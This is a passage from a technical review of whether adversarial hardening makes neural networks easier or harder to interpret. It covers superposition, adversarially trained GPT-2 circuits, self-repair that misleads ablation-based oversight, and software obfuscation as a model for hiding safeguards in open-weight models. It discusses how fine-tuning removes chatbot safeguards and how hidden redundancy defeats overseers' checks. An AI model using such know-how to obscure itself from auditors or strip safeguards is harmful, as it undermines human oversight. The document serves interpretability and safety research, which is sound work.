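How much this helps an attacker depends on how changes are limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, changing only the target adds 0.05, while changing all 51 features adds 0.30, six times as much. The overlap helps less when the limit is on the combined ℓ2 norm of the changes. The 50 nudges have a combined norm of about 0.35. Under that limit, changing only the target adds 0.35, and the best mixture of direct and indirect changes adds 0.43, about a fifth more. The damage to the whole output can be larger, since the same nudges also disturb other features.

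Elhage and colleagues measured that wider damage using attacks with an ℓ2 norm of up to a tenth of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains, because other good explanations already existed.

### Does overlap cause the vulnerability?

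A correlation in a toy model doesn't show whether attacks work through the overlaps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this by predicting what the attacks should look like. Their network receives evidence for k classes, compresses it into m dimensions and must identify the class with the most evidence. Because they designed the task, they could recompute the right answer after each change to the input and count only attacks that caused the network to answer incorrectly.

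For a linear network, they proved that the most effective change of a given ℓ2 norm is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W_e is the matrix that squeezes the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the original class and the class the attacker wants. The attacker should therefore also change the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how far their directions line up with w_t − w_s. Attacks found by ordinary gradient search matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

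The overlaps also explained why an attack on one network often fools another. When the input features were independent, separate training runs arranged the directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs made the runs produce nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. One attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

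Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that these classifiers' robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. If overlap between classes were the main weakness, those with ten dimensions should have been much harder to attack. Overlap in earlier layers might explain the result, or attackers may have exploited something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and accept that networks can be vulnerable without it.

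### Do more separable features bring robustness?

If overlap between features makes a network easier to attack, training the network to keep its features separate should make it harder to attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, studied "monosemantic" features, where each dimension responds to one concept. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on unlabelled photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. In one version, they forced the activations to be non-negative, which makes each dimension respond almost entirely to a single class. In another, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the ordinary network's activations. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of features, using labels with a known share of errors.

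| Features | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| SAE | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 48.1% |

The monosemantic features also improved accuracy on photographs with random noise. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the labelled photographs, keeping the features monosemantic raised accuracy by 3.9 points.

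All of these gains are against random errors or scarce data. In the worked example, random nudges moved the target by about 0.035 and coordinated ones by 0.25, so success against noise is weak evidence of success against an attacker. The main experiments did not include adversarial examples, but there is some evidence from other work. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which methods that promote interpretability, such as penalising large input gradients, also defended against attacks.

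Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a chatbot's safeguards, so Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights, with a version that makes the add-on's activations non-negative and therefore sparse. Another model scored the chatbot's answers for harmfulness, where lower is better. The original chatbot scored 4.83. After training to classify film reviews, it scored 7.90 with ordinary LoRA and 3.53 with the sparse version. After training on general instructions, the scores were nearly the same, at 6.12 with ordinary LoRA and 6.04 with the sparse version.

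Even the better result isn't tamper resistance in the sense that matters for open-weight models, because whoever does the fine-tuning has to choose the sparse method, and someone who wants to remove the safeguards can use ordinary LoRA. The researchers also measured how many of the add-on's activations were zero, but did not check whether people could understand the add-on any better.

Their theoretical argument compares storing only feature x₁ in one dimension with storing the combination x₁ − x₂. The combination separates the classes better when the labels are right, but x₁ alone does better once at least a quarter of them are wrong. The single feature is easier to read because the network has discarded x₂, and this loss is easy to overlook.

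### Training small networks against attacks

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the link in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used Elhage and colleagues' network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first varied sparsity across 30 networks, which changed how many features each network represented. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, possibly because each feature then overlaps with only one other, leaving an attacker few small contributions to combine.

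They then trained the networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this lowered the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared directly, adversarial training cut the average overlap between different features by about half. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried something similar and also reduced superposition, but they needed attacks with 80% of the input's norm to eliminate it. Defending a model against small input changes should therefore reduce overlap, but probably won't eliminate it.

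For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the classifiers' activations. With the same number of dictionary features active, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that those classifiers have less superposition, because an SAE should more easily describe a network with fewer features and less interference.

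The researchers could not change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. In real networks, they therefore tested only whether robustness affects superposition, using how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the network's activations as a proxy for superposition. They could think of no reason other than reduced superposition for the better reconstruction in robust networks, but a robust network's activations may also vary along fewer directions. That would make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Shi and colleagues also object that nobody has tested the proxy for such confounds.

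Gorton and Lewis did find more direct signs of interference. In the last stage of a ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 dictionary features on average. A strong attack, which adjusts the image over many steps, raised this to 351, as expected if the attack works by slightly changing many features at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, so weaker attacks either work differently or exploit interference much less.

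### The features that disappear

A network can reduce overlap by rearranging its features or by representing fewer of them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training made the same toy network represent fewer features. To imitate the distinction between robust and non-robust features, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped those 70 features and no others, shrinking their columns of W to almost nothing. Ordinary training dropped no features at the two highest sparsity levels.

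Part of this clean result comes from how Elimadi built the data. The strong features are 30 times as large as the faint ones, so squared errors in them can be up to 900 times as large. The attack could be as large as a tenth of the average input, whose size depends mostly on the strong features. At 90% sparsity, that allows a change of roughly 0.9, while a faint feature has a value of only about 0.19 when active. An attacker could erase any faint feature with a fraction of the allowed change, so keeping it would do little to reduce the network's error under attack. Features in real data won't divide so neatly into strong and faint, and Elimadi acknowledges that rebuilding a list of numbers is much simpler than classifying real images.

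Still, these networks become easier to interpret mostly because they represent fewer features. If a network goes from representing 100 features in 20 dimensions to representing 30 in the same 20 dimensions, the number of features per dimension falls from 5 to 1.5.

When a network stops representing a feature, its decisions don't become harder to explain, since it can't act on a feature it doesn't represent. Monitoring may become harder, however. Suppose a hospital runs a probe on a medical classifier's activations to detect images from an unapproved scanner. Scanners often leave only faint traces in an image. If adversarial training removes those traces from the activations, they can no longer mislead the classifier, but the probe also stops working.

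How much information an overseer loses depends on whether hardening mostly removes features or rearranges them. If robustness is a property of the feature itself, as in Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a robust network has to stop relying on non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer. If they are right, a developer could in principle keep the feature and change its direction, and the overseer would get the same information in a clearer form.

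Each view has some evidence. Elimadi's network dropped features, but Gorton and Lewis found that robust networks often withstood attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, which suggests that the features were also better arranged. Stevinson and colleagues left the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement to future work.

### When hardening adds features

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could leave image classifiers with either more or fewer features. They were testing whether it always leaves a network with fewer, as the toy models suggest.

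They needed a way to count features without knowing what they are. They trained an SAE on a layer's activations and worked out each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. From these shares they computed

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, then F = e^H, and finally ψ = F/N,

where N is the number of neurons in the layer. H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the activation is spread, and F is the "effective" number of features. If four features each have a quarter of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the dominant feature does most of the work. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues treat any value above 1 as superposition. In toy models with known features, their SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

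They then applied adversarial training to networks of various sizes, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They varied the difficulty of the task, partly by changing the number of classes. With two classes, the effective number of features increased, at most doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops in early layers. Results on clothing, which is harder to classify than digits, shifted towards fewer features.

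Size had the opposite effect to difficulty. Single-layer networks with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even on tasks with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call these regimes scarcity, where a network with little spare capacity drops features to become robust, and abundance, where a network with plenty of capacity adds defensive features.

In a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the deep layers no longer gained features.

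This may not contradict Gorton and Lewis, who also used ResNet18 networks. Their networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the ten in CIFAR-10, which would push them towards scarcity. But the two teams measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An increase in effective features also may not mean more overlap. A layer with 512 neurons could go from 50 effective features to 100 and still have room to keep them all at right angles, and the networks that gained features were the wide ones. F can also rise without any new features. In the four-feature example, it goes from 2.6 to 4 when the same features share the activation more evenly. The abundance result is therefore good evidence that hardening doesn't always reduce the number of features in use, but weaker evidence that it makes them overlap more.

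The pattern has exceptions. Moderate adversarial training sometimes added features where stronger training removed them, and some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. Bereska and colleagues could not explain either result. They also warn that the feature counts depend on the SAE's settings, so the counts are useful for comparing networks measured in the same way but not as absolute numbers.

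If the abundance regime is real, fewer features can't be the whole reason robust classifiers look clearer to people. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the added features may be closer to human concepts than the shortcuts they replace, or that the benefit to interpretability occurs only under scarcity. Their measure can't settle this, because it gives the number of features, not whether people can understand them.

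### Which regime would a language model be in?

There is reason to expect scarcity, because predicting text is very demanding and language models already seem short of room. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B has to choose between more than 128,000 possible tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes, using a representation with 4,096 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues counted 5,600 effective features in one early layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, many times the number of neurons they give for that layer. Under scarcity, hardening would make a model easier to read partly by removing some of what it represents.

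A large chatbot may have capacity to spare when it is hardened, because hardening usually means teaching it something much narrower than predicting text. Deciding whether to refuse a request is closer to a two-class problem, and the model has billions of parameters to solve it with. Bereska and colleagues speculate that very large models may escape capacity limits altogether. Such a model might add several new features that all detect harmful requests. An overseer trying to correct a tendency to refuse innocent questions would then have to find and deal with all of them.

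Adversarial training could also affect different layers in different ways, as it did in the ResNet-18. Many overseers read only one or a few layers of a language model, so they might find a hardened model clearer or more crowded depending on which layers they read.

None of this has been tested directly in large models. Bereska and colleagues left models with billions of parameters to future work. A fair test would train identical SAEs on the same model before and after hardening, compare the effective number of features in each layer, and separately check whether people or automated tools could explain those features. The closest evidence so far comes from SAEs trained on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards.

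## GPT-2 trained against perturbed word embeddings

The benefits of adversarial training for image classifiers may not carry over to text. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that robust features in other kinds of data don't match patterns people perceive the way they do in images, and that adversarial training can make explanations less accurate. In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) raised the related problem that ordinary adversarial training rewards text classifiers only for the right answer. In their illustration, a classifier judges both a film review and a reworded version of it positive, but bases the first judgment on the word "clever" and the second on the word "cinema".

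Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared standard and adversarially trained copies of GPT-2 Small on three measures, including circuit size. GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters, but researchers already knew a good deal about how it performs the main task in the comparison.

### The matched models

Elimadi further trained seven copies of the published GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. One copy, the standard model, was trained only to predict the next token. The other six were also trained to predict it while an attack perturbed their word embeddings.

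GPT-2 first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The attack shifts these vectors, taking ten steps to find small shifts that make the model's predictions as bad as possible. Depending on the copy, a shift could be at most 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length. Training minimised

L = (1 − α)·L_clean + α·L_adv,

where L_clean is the loss on ordinary text, L_adv is the loss under attack, and α was 0.2 or 0.5. A shifted embedding usually corresponds to no real word, so nobody could type this attack into a chatbot. Someone running the model on their own machine could apply it.

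The main comparison is between the standard model and the robust model, which is the copy trained with the largest shifts and the higher α. The attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.642 and the robust model's by 0.362. On geometric average, this cut the probability assigned to the correct next token to about 19% of its usual value for the standard model and about 70% for the robust model.

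Some models appear robust only because they are tested with a weak attack. In an early trial, Elimadi trained a model against a one-step attack, and its loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step attack. For the final comparison, Elimadi therefore required the hardened copies to have similar losses under both attacks, and four of the six did.

The two models also had to be equally good at the task, since a model that has partly lost an ability may have a smaller circuit just because there is less to explain. The task, indirect object identification, is to work out who receives something. After "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", the model should choose "Anna". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced GPT-2's circuit for this task and used it to design sentences that made the model choose the wrong name 23% of the time, although someone could have found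 such simple sentences without the circuit. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, the standard model was right 99.6% of the time and the robust model 99.4%.

Both models inherited this skill from the published GPT-2. When Elimadi trained a standard model from scratch, it reached 55.4%, barely better than guessing. The comparison therefore shows how hardening reshapes an existing circuit, but not what circuit would form in a model hardened from the start.

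### Simpler activations

Elimadi trained identically configured SAEs on both models' activations about two-thirds of the way through the network. Each SAE had 12,288 dictionary features and used an average of 32 per token. The squared error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and this held across three training runs of each SAE. Raw error depends partly on the length of the activation vectors, and after rescaling them all to the same length, the gap was about 12%.

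All six hardened copies had a lower SAE error than the standard model. However, for each size of attack, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 made the copy more robust but slightly raised its SAE error. SAE error is therefore an unreliable measure of how much hardening has changed a model.

The results for the number of active features were more consistent. At the words that matter for the task, the robust model had 1,196 active features, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. Elimadi also estimated how much each feature influenced the answer. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total influence, compared with 343 in the standard model. An overseer would have fewer features to inspect in the robust model, but these counts don't show whether a person could tell what the features mean.

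A third check, which did not use SAEs, measured how quickly the variation in the activations falls off from the strongest direction to the weakest. It fell off faster in the more robust copies, so the simpler activations are not just an artifact of the SAEs. But this also fits the rival explanation for the SAE results on image classifiers, that robust activations vary along fewer directions. The results are therefore stronger evidence of simpler activations than of less superposition.

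### Circuit size at different levels of faithfulness

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks that process each word's position separately. Elimadi treated these as a network with 32,491 connections and looked for the smallest set that could do the task. The procedure was as follows:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each connection affects the answer, using a method called EAP-IG.
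2. Keep the k connections with the largest estimated effects.
3. Give every other connection the value it would have if the two names in the prompt were swapped.
4. Measure the margin Y, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one.

The circuit's faithfulness is

F(k) = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_full − Y_swapped).

Suppose the full model has a margin of 4, which falls to −4 when every connection has its swapped value. A circuit with a margin of 3.2 then has a faithfulness of 7.2/8, or 90%. At 70% faithfulness the margin would be 1.6, so the circuit would still choose the right name, but much less decisively.

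| Connections kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

To reach 70% faithfulness, the robust model needed 1,000 connections and the standard model 512. At 80% and 85%, both needed 1,000. At 90%, the robust model still needed 1,000, but the standard model needed 4,000. At 95%, the robust model needed 2,000 and the standard model 16,000, which is about half the network and so hardly narrows down which connections matter.

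The answer reverses because the standard model's faithfulness rises quickly at first and then barely changes between 1,000 and 8,000 connections. This is probably because a few strong connections produce most of the standard model's behavior and thousands of weak ones produce the rest. Adversarial training may have removed many of those weak connections, as it removed faint features in Elimadi's toy networks. The GPT-2 experiments did not test this explanation.

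The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tried only certain circuit sizes. The standard model could have reached 95% anywhere between 8,000 and 16,000 connections, and the robust model anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000, so the true ratio is between 4 and 16. The robust model's faithfulness also drops from 97% to 92% when its circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 connections. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections, only one step below the standard model's 16,000 in the table. The robust model would still have its advantage at 90% under this stricter rule.

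Such drops can happen because a small circuit can match a model partly by chance. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that, on a single prompt, adding connections can move a circuit's answer away from the model's even while the circuit captures more of the computation. The ranking also did not distinguish connections that help the right answer from those that hurt it, so a larger circuit can include more harmful connections.

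The advantage at high faithfulness appeared in every comparison. All four hardened copies that passed the robustness check needed 1,000 or 2,000 connections for 90% faithfulness, and 2,000 for 95%. But all four were compared with the same standard model, so a quirk in its training would affect all four results. A new pair trained on a second web-text collection, FineWeb, is better evidence because it has its own standard model. In that pair, the robust model needed 1,000 connections for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000.

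The standard model's smaller circuit at 70% faithfulness did not replicate on FineWeb, where the robust model needed 512 connections and the standard model needed 1,000. So the evidence is fairly good that hardening shrinks high-faithfulness circuits for this task, but much weaker that it enlarges low-faithfulness ones. Each result still comes from a single circuit search per model on 200 prompts.

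### The faithfulness an auditor needs

An auditor who only wants to find the main mechanism can use a rough circuit, and hardening doesn't clearly help with that. Ruling out smaller influences requires high faithfulness, which is where the robust model has its advantage. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications mostly by income but slightly by the applicant's name. A circuit with 80% faithfulness could leave out the name's influence entirely, even though the name would decide some close cases.

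Circuit studies often accept a lower level of recovered performance. *GKnow* (2026), which studies gender bias in language models with seven and eight billion parameters, looked for circuits that recover at least 80% of the original performance. At that level, the circuits in Elimadi's main pair were the same size, so a study with this target would have found no effect of hardening on circuit size.

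The 95% figure is an average, so it can hide large errors on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for inputs where published circuits differed most from the full model. The circuit for indirect object identification failed to behave like GPT-2 on some ordinary sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2 circuits for this task often scored below zero on sentence types other than the one used to find them. Elimadi used two sentence patterns, so the smaller circuits might not match the model's behavior on others.

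A faithful circuit may also consist largely of parts the model needs for many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits from EAP-IG had almost no task specificity on average. Even 2,000 connections are far too many for a person to follow one by one, so the smaller circuit mostly helps by giving automated tools less to search.

### Self-repair and redundancy

Researchers often test what a component does by ablation, which means removing it. The test can mislead because other components may compensate for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score for the expected word. If a layer normally adds 1.0 to that score, removing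 it would lower the score by only about 0.3, so ablation would understate the layer's importance.

This model was trained without dropout, one suspected cause of self-repair. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, even when only a single attention head was removed. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model overcompensated.

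Some of this repair happens without backup components. Language models rescale their activations before producing an answer, so when one contribution disappears, the remaining ones can grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. Some later neurons also cancel part of what a head normally adds, and they cancel less when the head is gone. Because repair is usually incomplete, Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still identify most of the important components.

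GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification has backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads that supply the name lowers a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Redundancy of this kind protects a behaviour against an attacker who removes components. Some developers add it on purpose, as in the safety training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026). It also makes the behaviour harder to explain. If any one of three heads can do a job, an overseer who removes them one at a time sees no change and may conclude that none of them matters. Testing every group of three among GPT-2's 144 heads would take 487,344 experiments. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and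 Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work that found several faithful circuits for one task in large language models, including a circuit in which no single connection was indispensable.

Some behaviours seem to have no compact backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is alive. It removed a circuit with at least 85% faithfulness and searched again, but found no other circuit that worked. A backup could still be spread over a very large number of connections.

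Hardening could have given GPT-2 more backups without changing the circuit sizes Elimadi measured. A backup that does nothing until the main heads fail adds nothing to the margin, so a circuit can reach 95% faithfulness without it. EAP-IG also measures each connection while the main heads are working, when such a backup does nothing. When Gong and colleagues used EAP-IG to look for the eight known backups in GPT-2, its AUROC was 58%, barely better than guessing. Their own method, conditional co-ablation, scored 94%. It measures each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranks the heads by how much that effect grows.

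Elimadi applied conditional co-ablation to both models and added the backups it found. The standard model's behaviour was still easier to recover. But those circuits had only 10 to 14 components and were far below 85% faithfulness, so they don't check the results at 90% and 95% faithfulness. The robust model could have both a smaller working circuit and more dormant backups, which would make its normal behaviour easier for an overseer to understand but harder to remove.

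### Other tasks, attacks and models

Hardening made GPT-2 worse at a second task, in which the model had to complete a sentence about an event that began in, say, 1743 with a later year in the same century. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the other years. It fell from 0.671 in the standard model to 0.442 in the robust one. If both models put all their probability on two-digit endings, the probability of a later year would have fallen from about 84% to 72%. Across the six hardened copies, the score fell as robustness rose.

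The robust model also needed fewer connections to reach 95% faithfulness on this task (2,000 versus 8,000), but it had become worse at the task, so Elimadi does not count this as evidence. That leaves indirect object identification as the only task the two models did about equally well. Both were close to perfect at it, so harder sentences might reveal a loss of ability that this test missed.

Elimadi also hardened the model against only one kind of tampering, shifts in the word embeddings. This is very different from editing weights, and Elimadi did not test whether the robust model was harder to fine-tune or whether its behaviours were harder to remove. The experiment therefore supports the claim that resistance to small changes near the input can make a language model's circuits smaller, but it provides little evidence about the defences that open-weight models need most.

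Nobody appears to have published a similar matched comparison in a larger language model. One reason to expect a different result there is that Bereska and colleagues found that hardening can add features in image networks with spare capacity. Another is that layers interact differently in many other language models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. GPT-2 does not do this. In models with this pattern, some features that an SAE finds at one layer may be gone by the next, so finding fewer features at a layer would be weaker evidence of a simpler computation.

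An easier test than a full circuit comparison would be to run the same paraphrased sentences through a large model before and after hardening, and check whether its features become more stable across paraphrases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found, across several families of open-weight models, that the features that tools such as SAEs report can change substantially when someone rephrases a sentence. It adds that only a robust model should be expected to keep its dominant features when the input is adversarial.

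## Software obfuscation and the argument that tamper resistance favours entanglement

The image classifiers and GPT-2 became easier to interpret on several measures after developers hardened them against small changes at or near the input. Attackers of open-weight models usually change the weights instead, and the closest precedent for that is commercial software. Software companies have long sold programs to customers who control the machine, can inspect every instruction and may want to disable a licence check, so they have often made their programs harder to read.

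### Why protectors weave checks into a program

Collberg and Thomborson's *Watermarking, Tamper-Proofing, and Obfuscation* (2002) matches three threats with three defences. Obfuscation makes it harder to learn how a program works, watermarking shows where a pirated copy came from, and tamper-proofing makes a modified program fail. A developer could use tamper-proofing alone, but InformIT's *What Is Surreptitious Software?* describes the typical case as one in which the developer also makes the code confusing to analyse.

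A check that is separate from the rest of the program is easy to remove, which is one reason to combine the two. Suppose a program begins with the rule "if the licence is valid, continue; otherwise stop". The processor runs this as a comparison followed by a conditional jump. An attacker who finds the jump can replace it with one that always continues, and the rest of the program still works because nothing else in it depends on the check.

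A protector can make a program depend on its tamper check. Suppose the check computes a number from the program's code and gets 417 unless someone has altered the code. The protector then rewrites a line that computes a price p so that it computes p + check − 417. If an attacker deletes the check or alters the code, the prices come out wrong. But an attacker who understands the trick can replace the check with 417, so the protector also has to hide how the trick works.

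Aucsmith (1996), in *Tamper Resistant Software*, argued that protected software has to resist observation as well as modification. It must contain a secret, such as a cryptographic key, or an attacker could substitute other software that gives the expected responses. Aucsmith's design scatters the secret across the program and makes every installed copy different. It also interleaves tasks, running a small piece of each in turn, so an attacker can't let one finish and skip another. The protected code stays encrypted except for the block that is running, and each block updates a checksum that later blocks can use to detect whether an earlier one was missing or altered.

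This is functional entanglement built on purpose, and the design makes it hard to see.

Aucsmith thought it impossible to stop an attacker who controls the whole machine, and aimed only to make an attack take more effort than it was worth. *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques* calls such attackers "man-at-the-end", and anyone who downloads a model's weights is in the same position. Delaying an attack may be enough for a game developer, because games earn most of their revenue shortly after release. Delay is much less useful for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since people can keep copies of the weights for years.

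### Ideal obfuscation is impossible

*Obfuscation* (2026), a post on Vitalik Buterin's blog, compares the traditional practice of shuffling a program's logic to the Caesar cipher, an ancient and easily broken code. Cryptographers wanted provably secure obfuscation, which required an exact definition.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, a full version of a 2001 paper) defines an ideal obfuscator, which turns a program into a new one that computes the same function. Anything someone can efficiently work out from the new program's code, they could also efficiently work out just by running the original on inputs of their choice. The paper proves that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

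Two small programs show why. Both use two long random strings, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α and 0 otherwise. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only run C and D will almost never guess α, so they can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed C's code into D and get 1. The code therefore reveals something that running the programs on chosen inputs does not.

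Barak and colleagues proved a stronger result for a family of single programs. Anyone who has the code of any efficient version of one of these programs can reconstruct the original source code, but this is infeasible for someone who can only run the program. The impossibility of obfuscation also holds for constant-depth threshold circuits, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. These circuits resemble simple neural networks because each unit adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

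The theorem only rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, so it does not imply that people can always read a neural network. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and a developer might still be able to hide a particular safeguard in a particular model.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Take any two programs C₁ and C₂ of the same size k that give the same output on every input. For every efficient test A, an indistinguishability obfuscator O must satisfy

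|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k),

where α(k) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in k. In other words, nobody can efficiently tell which of the two programs the developer obfuscated.

Suppose two versions of a chatbot are the same size and give the same answers, but one handles refusals in a separate block of code and the other spreads refusal throughout its code. After indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), an attacker can't tell which version they have. If no efficient method can remove refusal from the obfuscated second version, none can remove it from the obfuscated first version either. A developer could therefore write a readable safeguard and still release a model in which it is as hard to find as an entangled one.

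The definition does not require the obfuscated program to be hard to understand. Given unlimited time, an obfuscator could go through all programs of the right size in alphabetical order and return the first one that behaves like the original. This satisfies the definition because the obfuscator returns the same program for all equivalent programs of the same size, but that program might be easy to read. An obfuscated model gives the same answers as the original, so an overseer can still test its behaviour.

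For nearly two decades, every proposed way to build iO efficiently relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) built it from four long-studied assumptions. One of these, learning with errors (LWE), concerns equations of the form b = sA + e, where A and b are public, s is secret and e is a small random error. The error should make b look random, whereas without it anyone could find s with ordinary algebra.

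"Efficient" here means only that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), also on Buterin's blog, estimates that one of the mainstream schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer scheme, diamond iO, is faster but relies on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible. With iO, a program can therefore in principle hide a safeguard from everyone who has its code, but no developer can apply iO to a language model today.

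AI systems have also begun to break the assumptions behind neighbouring parts of cryptography. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) reports that, because of an AI-discovered quantum algorithm, two structured versions of LWE are no longer considered hard for quantum computers. Jain and colleagues use the unstructured version, and another of their assumptions would fail against a large quantum computer anyway. In October 2026, an AI-generated proof refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Jain and colleagues do not assume. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof gives an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, that runs in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). A 3-SAT algorithm that ran in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows, would threaten assumptions like theirs, but Fortnow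 notes that the new one doesn't come close. A safeguard hidden in released weights would still have to survive years of such discoveries.

### The argument applied to AI models

Developers of AI models don't use iO, and they harden models by training them. The argument that this leads to entanglement has four premises:

1. An attacker has to find a safeguard to remove it.
2. A safeguard that is easy to find is easy to remove.
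3. Training a model to resist removal therefore favours safeguards that are hard to find, or that nobody can separate from the model's useful abilities without damage.
4. Overseers find such safeguards harder to read.

All four hold fairly well for a licence check. They hold less well for neural networks.

### Attackers who don't need to find the safeguard

Someone who wants to erase a refusal direction has to find it first, but someone who fine-tunes the model doesn't, because the training algorithm computes how to change each weight.

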